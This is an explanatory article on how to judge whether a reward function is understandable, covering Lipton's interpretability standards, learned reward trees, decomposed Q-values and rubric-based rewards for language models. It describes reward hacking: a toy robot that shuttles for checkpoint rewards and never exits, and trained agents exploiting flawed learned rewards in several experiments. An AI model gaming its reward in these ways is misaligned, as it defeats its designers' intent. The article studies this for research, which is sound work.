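# Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as standards for an understandable reward function

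## What a reward function is, and three ways to understand one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts, receives a number that scores what it just did, and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher scores. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. Engineers have used this method to train walking robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots.

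Training pushes the agent towards whatever scores well, so the reward function gives clues about what the agent will do. Many researchers want reward functions that people can understand, but they mean different things by "understand". Some want a rule short enough to work out by hand. Others want every part of the rule to have a meaning, or want to understand the procedure that produced it. A more sceptical view is that the inside of the rule matters little and only the resulting behaviour counts.

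### States, actions, rewards and returns

In a small example, a robot moves along a row of three cells, A, B and C, starting on B. From B it can move to A or C, but from A it can only move back to B. The robot receives a reward of 2 each time it enters A and no reward for entering B. Entering C gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, meaning one complete run.

The state is the situation at a given moment, here just the cell the robot occupies, and an action is one of the moves open to it. A reward function, written R(s, a, s′), takes the current state s, the action a and the next state s′, and returns a number. For the robot the whole function fits on one line:

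R(s, a, s′) = 2 if s′ is A, 10 if s′ is C, and 0 otherwise.

The reward here depends only on the next state. In other tasks, a designer might also penalize the energy an action uses or reward a change from one state to another.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. "Always move right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin whenever you are on B". Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defines a policy as a map from each state to a set of probabilities over actions, which covers both examples.

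Training does not aim at the largest next reward. It aims at the largest return, the sum of rewards over a whole course of action, with later rewards counted for less. If the rewards arrive in the order r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, as 9 if it comes one step later, and as 8.1 one step after that. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task could go on for ever. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The word "expected" is there because in most tasks the same action can lead to different results, so one has to average over them. The robot's moves always succeed, and no averaging is necessary.

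Devidze's full description of a task has six parts: the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the discount factor, the starting conditions and the reward function. The optimal policy depends on all six, not only on the reward function.

### Rewards that nobody wrote down

Nobody can write a one-line rule for what makes a good answer to a question about grief or a good summary of a novel. Reinforcement learning from human feedback developed around problems like these. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which is a reward function learned from data. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score those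 answers with the reward model, and train the language model towards higher scores.

The data usually take the form of comparisons because people are inconsistent when they hand out numerical marks. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it works better to show someone two outputs and ask which is better. The reward model, often a language model itself, then has to find numbers that fit the choices. The standard link between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, which *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states as

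P(a₁ preferred to a₀, given s) = σ(R(s, a₁) − R(s, a₀)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here s is the user's prompt, and a₁ and a₀ are two complete answers to it. If the answers have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance that a person prefers a₁. If a₁ scores 2 points more, the chance is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the predicted chances. A score of 3.7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

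Hand-written rewards are still used. Lambert describes training on "verifiable" rewards, for tasks where a program can check the answer, as the newest type of training applied to language models after their initial training on text. A typical rule of this kind adds one term for a correct answer and another for the right format. Rewards in current use therefore include both rules simple enough for a schoolchild to apply and neural networks that nobody could evaluate on paper, and a standard of understanding has to cover both.

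### Lipton's definitions

Much of the vocabulary for such standards comes from a short paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton objected that researchers kept calling models "interpretable" without defining the word, and he argued that it covered several distinct ideas. He sorted these into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from a model, whether or not one understands how it works. Transparency has three levels: the whole model, its parts, and the procedure that trained it.

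Simulatability is transparency of the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the output. Lipton noted that this could limit either the size of the model or the work of running it, and that the two can differ greatly. For example, a balanced tree of yes-or-no questions with 4,096 endpoints is far too big to take in, but a person can reach an endpoint by answering twelve questions. He granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition restrict disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, no family of models is inherently understandable. A long enough list of rules fails, and a compact neural network might be easier to simulate than a deep decision tree.

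Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. In Lipton's example of a decision tree in a hospital, one branching point might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The standard rules out even a simple formula if its features are anonymous or heavily processed by engineers. Lipton warned against accepting the standard blindly, because the weights of a simple model can be fragile.

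Algorithmic transparency is about the learning procedure. For linear models (weighted sums of the inputs), mathematicians can prove that training converges to a single solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. This gives some confidence about what will happen when the model is later retrained automatically. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning's training methods plainly worked, but that researchers could not guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

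A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Training a linear model with ten thousand inputs may provably converge, but nobody could compute the model's output by hand. A neural network with four hidden units is easy to compute on paper, but those units may not correspond to any concept people have a word for. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first.

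Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, pictures that highlight the influential parts of an input, and comparisons with similar cases. They can be useful and don't affect the model's accuracy, but they may not show how the model reached its output. One of Lipton's examples is a reinforcement learning system built by Krening and colleagues, in which one model chose actions to maximise its discounted return and another explained the strategy in words. The explaining model was trained on explanations from human players, so its sentences could sound plausible without being faithful to the agent's decisions. Lipton thought people were similar, since they meet none of his three standards of transparency and the processes they use to explain their decisions may be distinct from those they use to make them.

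### Carrying the terms over to rewards

Apart from that example, Lipton kept almost entirely to supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new input, such as "spam" for an email. He deliberately left reinforcement learning for future work. In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he explained that supervised learning dominated practical use at the time, and that he wanted to examine the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Applying his terms to reward functions therefore extends what he wrote.

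These standards extend naturally enough to reward functions, but a reward function's output is used differently from a classifier's. A spam filter outputs the verdict itself, so a person who can simulate the filter can predict what it will do with the next email. A reward function outputs a number used to train a policy, and the policy is what acts. A person could therefore simulate the reward function perfectly without simulating any part of the policy.

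In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) applied Lipton's definitions to one component at a time. They saw little to learn from asking whether an entire reinforcement learning system is simulatable, since practical systems hardly ever are. Under their approach, one system can have a simulatable reward model but decision-making that is only decomposable, while another can have a simulatable reward model and simulatable decision-making but inputs that are not interpretable. Studying the reward separately has since become more common, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups together methods whose interpretability comes from the reward function alone.

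Algorithmic transparency needs the most care here because there can be two learning procedures. One fits a reward model to people's comparisons, and the other trains the agent on the resulting rewards. A person can understand one without understanding the other. Somebody wrote down the robot's reward, so no learning procedure produced it, but a procedure still turns it into a policy.

Papers also use these terms differently. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) lists Lipton's properties as simulatability, decomposability and "transparency", although Lipton uses "transparency" for all three. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to inspection. A published formula would meet that standard even if nobody understood the training that produced it. *Evaluating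 Explainable AI* (2020) uses "simulatability" for how well people predict a model's behaviour in an experiment, whereas Lipton uses it for whether a person can carry out the model's calculation. These two senses are fairly close for a spam filter, but they can differ completely for a reward function, because the behaviour being predicted is that of the agent trained on it.

### Three questions to ask of a reward function

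It helps to be specific about what a person hopes to predict. There are at least three things one might try to work out from a reward function:

- What does this step earn?
- Which of two courses of action earns more?
- What will the trained agent do?

Finding the reward for a single step takes one application of the reward function. When the robot moves from B to A, it earns 2 because it entered A. Comparing two given courses of action is arithmetic once one knows which states will follow which actions and what the discount factor is. Predicting what the trained agent will do is harder, because one has to find the best policy among all possible ones and then judge whether training will find it too.

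The robot shows how far apart these can be. Its reward function is about as simple as a reward function gets. It is simulatable at a glance, and both of its non-zero numbers have a plain meaning: 2 for a visit to A, 10 for reaching C. Somebody who reads that line and stops there will probably expect the robot to go to C, since 10 is five times 2. With γ = 0.9, these are the returns from B:

| Course of action | Rewards in order | Return |
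|---|---|---|
| Go straight to C | 10 | 10.00 |
| Visit A once, then go to C | 2, 0, 10 | 10.10 |
| Visit A twice, then go to C | 2, 0, 2, 0, 10 | 10.18 |
| Shuttle between B and A for ever | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 10.53 |

The last figure is the return from endless shuttling, V. The robot earns 2 on entering A and nothing on coming back to B, so after two steps it is back where it started. The two-step delay multiplies the return from then on by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So V = 2 + 0.81V, which gives V = 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.53.

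The optimal robot never leaves, because delaying the 10 by two steps lowers its discounted value by 1.9, while the trip to A that fills those two steps adds 2. The same comparison holds every time the robot returns to B. A slightly smaller discount factor would reverse the choice, but the discount factor is not part of the reward function.

If the designer wanted the robot to reach C and added the reward at A as a little encouragement, this is reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly without doing what its designers wanted. It can happen even when the designer knows the exact reward for every step. Devidze repeats a textbook example of the same problem, in which a robot rewarded for collecting rubbish could make more rubbish in order to collect it.

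Even the calculation identifies only the optimal policy, which a trained robot may not learn. The return from shuttling is about 5 per cent higher than the return from going straight to C, so a robot that learned only rough estimates of the two could easily settle on C.

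## The view that a reward should be small enough to compute by hand

Anyone can evaluate the three-cell robot's reward at a glance, and people who hold this view want rewards for real tasks to be as close to that as possible. Their best argument compares the reward with the policy. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) suggests that a capable agent may have a simple objective but very complicated ways of reaching it. The paper borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict any single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive at the airport.

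Michaud and colleagues expect this gap to widen because they think the complexity of human objectives will stay constant or grow slowly, while policies could become much more complicated as agents become more capable. If so, policies will become harder to read much faster than rewards will.

Examining the reward also has practical uses. When a trained agent behaves badly, people often can't tell from watching it whether the reward was wrong or training failed to find a good policy for that reward. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, add that a policy is tied to one body and one environment, whereas knowing the reward can help people understand how the agent would act with a different body or in a different environment.

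However, this argument only shows that rewards may be simpler than policies. A reward could be a thousand times simpler than the policy and still take a week to evaluate on paper, and Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down by hand. Defenders of small rewards must therefore also claim that a small reward does nearly as well as a large one on a useful range of tasks, which experiments can test.

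### Two ways to be small

Lipton's two limits, on the size of a model and on the work of running it, both apply to a reward function written as a decision tree. Suppose the tree has 16 endpoints, or leaves, each holding one reward, and every route from the top to a leaf passes through 4 yes-or-no tests. The tree contains 15 tests in total (1 at the top, then 2, 4 and 8), but a person applies only 4 of them to score a single step.

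A person can verify the reward for one step with only the short calculation. To find where an agent might collect high rewards, they have to read all 15 tests, because training can lead the agent to any leaf, including one nobody thought to check. Total size is therefore the more relevant limit for prediction.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured running time and size separately, though for policies rather than rewards. They trained simple models to imitate neural-network policies, rewrote these models as programs with every operation spelled out, and recorded each program's running time per decision and size in bytes. Trees ran faster than small neural networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. These measures are only stand-ins for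 human effort, since no people read the programs.

### Building a reward tree from preferences

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced a way to learn reward trees from human preferences. They wanted a human-readable alternative to neural networks. Each test in a tree compares one quantity with a threshold, such as "is the distance to the goal at least 5.84?"

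Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, refined the method. Their version works as follows:

1. A judge compares pairs of trajectories, which are recorded runs of the agent, and picks the better one in each pair.
2. The algorithm gives each trajectory an estimated return. It chooses these numbers so that the Bradley–Terry formula makes the judge's choices as probable as possible.
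3. It divides each estimated return equally among the steps of that trajectory. The reward for a leaf is the average of these shares over all the steps that fall in the leaf.
4. It grows the tree from a single leaf. It tries splitting each leaf on each quantity at many thresholds, keeps the split that leaves the fewest preferences wrongly predicted, and repeats. It stops when no single split helps or the tree has 100 leaves.
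5. It prunes the tree by removing tests one at a time, then selects the version with the best balance between wrong predictions and number of leaves.

For example, suppose three flights of 20 steps have estimated returns of 20, 10 and 4. Their steps are then worth 1, 0.5 and 0.2 each. If a leaf contains 4 steps from the best flight, 2 from the middle one and 3 from the worst, its reward is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2)/9, or about 0.62.

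The agent uses this tree as its reward and produces new trajectories, the judge compares some of them with older ones, and the algorithm grows the tree again. Because the averaging is simple, a person can trace any leaf's reward back to the data. In one aircraft tree, the leaf for flying too low contained 30 steps from four flights. In all 49 comparisons between a flight that entered this leaf and one that entered the neighbouring leaf, the judge preferred the flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf.

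However, equal shares are a crude way to assign credit. Every step in a trajectory gets the same share, even if the trajectory won its comparisons because of one good step.

### How well the trees worked

Bewley and Lecue tried their original method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a robot car to a goal, and crossing a maze containing lava to reach food. They used about 600 preferences per task, roughly an hour of a person's time. In one set of tests, a program with access to each task's standard reward supplied the preferences. Agents trained on the resulting trees did as well as agents trained on the standard reward on the pendulum and car tasks, and slightly worse on the other two.

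They then collected preferences from 62 people. The trees still worked for the pendulum and the spacecraft, but they failed for the maze and the car. The maze tree gave a large reward to the whole upper third of the maze, so the agent went there and had no incentive to continue to the food. According to Bewley and Lecue, this happened because most of the recorded runs that reached the upper third had also reached the food. With equal shares, the algorithm couldn't identify the final stretch as the part people cared about. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a learned reward favours something that merely tends to accompany success.

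The car's tree had a similar fault. It penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting position, and within the corridor it gave some reward for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and most of the successful runs in the data had simply driven forward. Bewley and Lecue identified the faulty tests by reading the tree, but they described this as diagnosing behaviour they had already seen.

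A reader might still not have predicted the behaviour. The tree gave its highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal, so a quick reading would suggest that the car would go there. But in one training run that Bewley and Lecue examined closely, the agent learned within 50 episodes to avoid the penalties. This limited its exploration, and it largely collected moderate rewards elsewhere.

Another failure would have been easier to foresee. One person gave feedback on the spacecraft while the agent was training, and the experimenters stopped updating the reward tree after 100 episodes. The tree gave a high reward for being near the ground at any vertical speed, and the agent came down fast and crashed. When the experimenters spread the same number of preferences over more of the training, the new tree penalised fast descent and the agent landed softly.

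The comparison with neural networks comes from the aircraft study. Bewley and colleagues used three simulated tasks for a fast jet: following another aircraft on a straight path, chasing one that turns erratically, and approaching a runway. Engineers helped choose 30 quantities for the trees to test, such as altitude and roll angle. A program with a known reward formula, rather than pilots, supplied 1,000 preferences over 200 flights, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

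They measured how much return an agent lost by using the learned reward in place of the true formula, as a fraction of the loss from acting at random. Zero means no loss, 1 means no better than random, and a negative number means that the agent did better than one using the true formula. An earlier version of the study, *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), reports the same medians:

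| Task | Neural network | Tree, newer splitting rule | Tree, original splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The networks did better on every task, but trees with around 20 leaves came close on two of them. The gap was widest on Follow, where the true reward is a weighted sum of three quantities, probably because a tree has to approximate a smooth slope with a series of flat steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees may catch up as the true reward becomes less linear, though they say this needs more experiments. Both kinds of model tolerated errors in about 20 per cent of the preferences before performance dropped significantly.

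Bewley and colleagues also examined their best Chase tree, which had 17 leaves. The true formula set an ideal distance of 20 from the other jet and a heavy penalty for flying below an altitude of 50. The tree had the right altitude threshold, and the agent flew below it in only 8 of 500 flights. But the tree's smallest distance threshold was 43.3, so none of its tests could distinguish a distance of 20 from one of 40. A careful reader would have caught this mistake, yet the agent using this tree scored slightly better on the true formula than an agent using the formula itself. The tree also tested quantities absent from the formula, such as closing speed, and the researchers think these may have helped the agent.

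### Trees that weigh every input

These trees are called axis-aligned because each test uses one quantity. Someone has to supply those quantities, and when the agent sees only raw images, there may be no ready-made number for "altitude". Kalra and Brown therefore used differentiable trees, which can be trained directly on pixels. Each test computes a score from all the inputs (a weighted sum in the simplest version) and converts it into a probability of going left. The reward is the sum of the leaf rewards, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf. Because these probabilities change smoothly with the weights, standard neural-network training can adjust the whole tree at once.

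This makes the calculation much longer. One of their tasks used 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and the digit determined the reward. The tree for all ten digits had 15 tests and 16 leaves, the same shape as the example above. But each test had 784 weights, one per pixel, so computing a reward takes 15 × 784 = 11,760 multiplications. An axis-aligned tree of the same shape needs 4 comparisons.

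Kalra and Brown found this tree hard to interpret. A smaller tree, with 3 tests for the digits 0 to 3, was readable with the help of heat maps showing which pixels mattered. Bewley and colleagues had avoided tests that combine many quantities because such tests are much harder to read.

Kalra and Brown also tried a simpler output, the reward of the single most probable leaf, which is easier to trace than the full sum. On the ten-digit task, agents trained this way got 92.9 per cent of the best possible return, compared with 97.3 per cent for the full sum and 97.7 per cent for a neural network. Results on two Atari games were mixed, and the trees' typical scores were well below a neural network's: at best 29 against 49 on Breakout, and 95 against 255 on Beam Rider. In both games, the best tree score came from the full sum.

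All these tree experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and use simulators and old video games. Kalra and Brown left the reward models used for language models to future work. More recent work on small rewards returns to weighted sums. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) chooses them partly because they are interpretable. In its method, people compare trajectories, each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the result is the full set of combinations that fit the answers. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) relies more on named concepts, such as helpfulness and correctness, than on small size.

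### From one reward to a whole course of action

Even with a very small reward, predicting what the agent will do takes a large calculation. If an agent chooses among 4 actions at each of 20 steps, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible action sequences. Checking one per second would take nearly 35,000 years. Shortening the reward speeds up each check but does not reduce the number of sequences.

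Nobody has to go through the whole list, so this somewhat overstates the difficulty. If the task has a manageable number of states, one can work backwards from the last step and keep only the best continuation from each state. With 1,000 states and moves whose results are predictable, that takes 1,000 × 4 × 20 = 80,000 small calculations, which would still take a person months, though a computer would finish them in a moment.

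An aircraft's position and speed vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to work through. The agent in the aircraft study approximated the search by trying 200 plans at every step, each ten steps long, and scoring them with the reward tree. It needed five neural networks to predict where the aircraft would go. A person doing this by hand could easily read the tree but could not work through the networks.

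The airport example seems to avoid the problem, since the passenger doesn't compare any routes. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes the same kind of prediction about the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He can make it without knowing much about how Kasparov will succeed, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve on the board and trusts him to be strong enough to achieve it.

But unlike "get to the airport", a reward function may not specify the outcome it favours. The three-cell robot gets 10 for reaching C, but a perfectly competent robot never goes there. Before using Yudkowsky's argument, a reader has to work out which outcome the reward favours, and that may require the search the argument was supposed to avoid.

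Defenders can reply that a readable reward is useful for the more modest purpose of finding mistakes, which doesn't require solving for the best policy. Comparing two 20-step trajectories on the 16-leaf tree takes 2 × 20 × 4 = 160 tests and some addition. Somebody who is worried about a particular behaviour can write it down and compare its return with that of the intended behaviour. If the unwanted behaviour earns more, the reward is faulty. For the three-cell robot, it is enough to compare endless shuttling with going straight to C. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) fits weighted sums to preferences between trajectories so that people can settle on a reward without running the agent.

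Kalra and Brown give a good example of a mistake that a person can catch by reading the tree before training an agent on it. In CartPole, an agent has to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart within a stretch of track. Their tree had 3 tests and rewarded small pole angles, but it had no clear limit on the cart's position. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart could run off the track. Agents trained on this tree averaged at least 190 points out of 200 from the normal starting position, so watching them would have suggested that the reward worked. When they started at the edge of the track, they averaged about 8, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward.

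In Beam Rider, a shooting game, Kalra and Brown also found a fault in the reward by reading the tree before training. The tree gave no reward for the yellow flash that follows a hit on an enemy ship, apparently because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. The trained agents moved to one end of the screen and never fired. Kalra and Brown don't claim to have predicted that strategy from the tree.

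In both cases the researchers knew what the right reward was, which makes mistakes easier to spot. Some mistakes also turn out not to matter. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, for example, some learned rewards had large errors but still produced good policies. When comparing trajectories, one bad result is enough to show that a reward is faulty, but any number of good results can't rule out that training will find a trajectory nobody thought to write down.

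## The view that each part of the reward should have a meaning

A good answer to a medical question has to be correct, mention the dangerous possibilities, ask for missing facts and stay readable. No tree with 16 leaves can score all of that. Defenders of decomposability accept that some rewards will be too large to compute by hand, but they want every part to mean something on its own, so that people can inspect, argue about and correct the reward one part at a time.

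People already treat public budgets like this. Nobody can hold a whole national budget in mind, but a nurse can find the line for hospital staffing and object that it is too low. Similarly, a doctor who has never trained a model can read "asks where the patient lives" in a list of scored criteria and say whether it belongs there. If it doesn't, someone can delete it without changing the other criteria.

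Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026), in *ARCANE*, built a system around this advantage. One model questions the person who wants a task done and writes a list of weighted criteria. That person can check and reweight the criteria without retraining the models that do the work. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, want formal procedures for contesting and revising such criteria. They also note that technical reports for several large models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, describe criteria of this kind.

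### What a weight means

The simplest decomposable reward is linear:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s).

Each φᵢ is a feature, a number that describes one aspect of the state, and wᵢ is that feature's weight. For the three-cell robot, the state s is the cell the robot has just entered. The first feature is 1 if that cell is A and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the cell is C and 0 otherwise. The first term, with weight 2, is the checkpoint component, and the second, with weight 10, is the exit component.

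A weight is the change in reward when its feature rises by one and the other features stay the same. The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their features. If an exit has five times the weight of a checkpoint visit, one exit is worth five visits before discounting. This reading works just as well with a thousand features, even though nobody could do the whole sum by hand.

However, a weight depends on how its feature is measured. If a designer changes a distance from kilometres to metres, the weight has to shrink by a factor of 1,000 to keep the reward the same. A weight estimated from data also depends on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

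Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a vaccine halves everyone's risk of flu:

| Group | Vaccinated people | Flu cases among them | Unvaccinated people | Flu cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| High risk | 160 | 32 (20%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Everyone | 360 | 37 (10.3%) | 640 | 46 (7.2%) |

A model that predicts flu from vaccination alone will give vaccination a positive weight, as if it caused flu, because vulnerable people get vaccinated more often. Once the model also has an input for who is at high risk, the weight becomes negative.

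This problem affects rewards learned from preferences but not hand-written ones, where adding a feature leaves the existing weights unchanged. Suppose people prefer accurate answers and dislike padding, but the accurate answers they see are mostly long. A reward with a feature for length but none for accuracy could end up with a positive weight on length, and adding a feature for accuracy could turn that weight negative. Both rewards might fit the data fairly well, but someone reading the first would conclude that people like long answers.

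### Splitting the value of an action

Reward components describe single steps. The usual measure of an action's long-run consequences is the Q-value, Q^π(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy π. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), an ordinary Q-value hides the positive and negative factors behind a decision because it mixes them into one number.

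When the reward is a sum of components, one can split the Q-value in the same way. Write R_t for the reward at step t, and R_{c,t} for the part of it that comes from component c. Then:

1. By definition, Q^π(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t R_t], where E stands for the expected value.
2. Each reward is the sum of its components, so this equals E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_c R_{c,t}].
3. The order of addition doesn't matter, so one can collect all the terms for each component: E[Σ_c Σ_t γ^t R_{c,t}].
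4. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, which gives Σ_c E[Σ_t γ^t R_{c,t}] = Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a).

The last two steps work only if the reward is linear in its components, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) points out. They would fail, for example, if the reward were the smaller of two components.

People often drop the π and write Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a), but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* keeps it, and the robot shows why it matters. These are the decomposed Q-values for the robot's two moves from B, under two different assumptions about what it does afterwards:

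| What the robot does on later visits to B | First move | Checkpoint | Exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left (optimal) | Left | 10.53 | 0 | 10.53 |
| Always goes left (optimal) | Right | 0 | 10 | 10.00 |
| Always goes right | Left | 2 | 8.1 | 10.10 |
| Always goes right | Right | 0 | 10 | 10.00 |

The first two rows explain the robot's behaviour well. It stays because its checkpoint rewards add up to slightly more than the exit is worth. The temporal method splits the same 10.53 by time: 2 now, 1.62 two steps later, 1.31 two steps after that, and so on. Each visit adds much less than 10, but the total exceeds 10 because the visits never stop.

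However, a reader can calculate those two rows only if they already know that the robot will keep going left. A reader who expects it to leave at the next opportunity will get the third row, in which the robot takes a short detour and then exits. The arithmetic in that row is correct, but the trained robot will do something else.

The third row at least shows that the reader guessed wrong. Going left yields 10.10 and going right yields 10, so a robot that maximises its return would not always go right. The reader can then change the guess and recalculate. But repeating this is a standard way of finding an optimal policy, so the reader would be solving the task rather than reading the reward.

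Finding the best policy for each component separately and adding the returns can overstate what a robot can earn. With only the checkpoint reward, the best return after going left is 10.53, and with only the exit reward it is 8.1. No robot can earn the total of 18.63, because it would have to stay forever to earn the first amount and leave to earn the second.

In larger tasks, the agent learns its decomposed Q-values from experience. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on a simple strategy game with six reward components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts. A separate neural network estimated each component's Q-value, and the researchers drew the six estimates as bars to see whether they helped people new to AI.

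The bars showed that the agent often predicted large losses from damage to friendly forts even when it was about to attack an enemy. This was odd because, after training, it never seemed to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. The researchers traced the fault to the learning method, which includes the agent's exploratory moves in its estimates. A single total would have hidden the fault, and nobody could have found it by reading the reward, because the component for friendly damage was clear.

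### Rubrics

For language models, the most common decomposed reward is now the rubric, a list of written criteria with weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 items. A language model wrote the items after reading a reference answer, and marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, another language model, called the judge, decides whether an answer satisfies each item. The reward is the weighted share of items satisfied:

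r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j,

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and c_j is 1 if the judge passes item j and 0 if not. The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they phrased positively ("avoids misinformation"). For example, take a rubric with one item of each type. An answer that satisfies everything except the important item scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9, or about 0.76.

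Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. They compared the weighted sum with a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10. The single-mark version did best overall. Compared with training on a judge's mark without any rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7 per cent on a set of difficult science questions. The researchers considered the weighted sum easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. A designer may therefore have to choose between better results and knowing how the parts combine.

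Some of the brittleness comes from adding up the item scores. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) notes that when every item has the same weight, several minor items can outweigh an essential one, and overlapping items give repeated credit for the same property. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) corrects for the overlap by choosing weights that account for how strongly the items' scores correlate. But an item's weight then depends again on which other items are in the list, much as the weight on vaccination did.

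Addition also discards information. If two items have equal weight, an answer that passes only the first gets the same reward as an answer that passes only the second, even if one item is much harder. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the items like exam questions of different difficulty and estimate the overall quality that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures. Averaged over four datasets, models trained on this estimate satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than models trained on the weighted sum. But the reward is harder to understand, because an item no longer adds a fixed amount to it.

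### Rubrics learned from preferences

Writing a new rubric for every prompt is a lot of work, even for a language model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, instead learn one general rubric from people's comparisons. Their method, also known as Auto-Rubric, doesn't train any neural network:

1. A language model looks at two answers, one of which people preferred, and writes criteria that would explain the choice.
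2. A judge applies the criteria without being told which answer people preferred. If it picks the wrong answer, the language model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times.
3. The criteria from many comparisons go into a pool. An algorithm turns each one into a vector that represents its meaning, then selects a small set whose vectors point in very different directions, so that near-duplicates drop out.
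4. The process repeats in batches of ten comparisons until new criteria add almost nothing. The language model then groups the survivors under five headings.

The process stopped after 70 comparisons, with about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues tested the result on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a judge or reward model picks the better answer. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored 80.91 per cent with the rubric and 74.37 per cent without it. A conventional reward model of the same size and family, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.20 per cent.

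The comparison is impressive but slightly overstates the benefit of rubrics. Another conventional 8-billion-parameter model in the same results scored 86.50 per cent. Most of the judge's accuracy also came from the judge itself, which scored 74 per cent before it saw any criteria. The rubric did seem to reduce the reward for length alone, though. A chatbot trained on data labelled by the judge won 57.0 per cent of its comparisons on one benchmark after a correction for style, against 50.3 per cent for a chatbot trained with labels from a conventional reward model.

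In Auto-Rubric, the judge reads both answers and the whole rubric, then names a winner. No formula adds up the parts. A person can delete a criterion and measure how much accuracy falls, but cannot look up how many points it contributed to a particular decision.

### Reward models built from internal features

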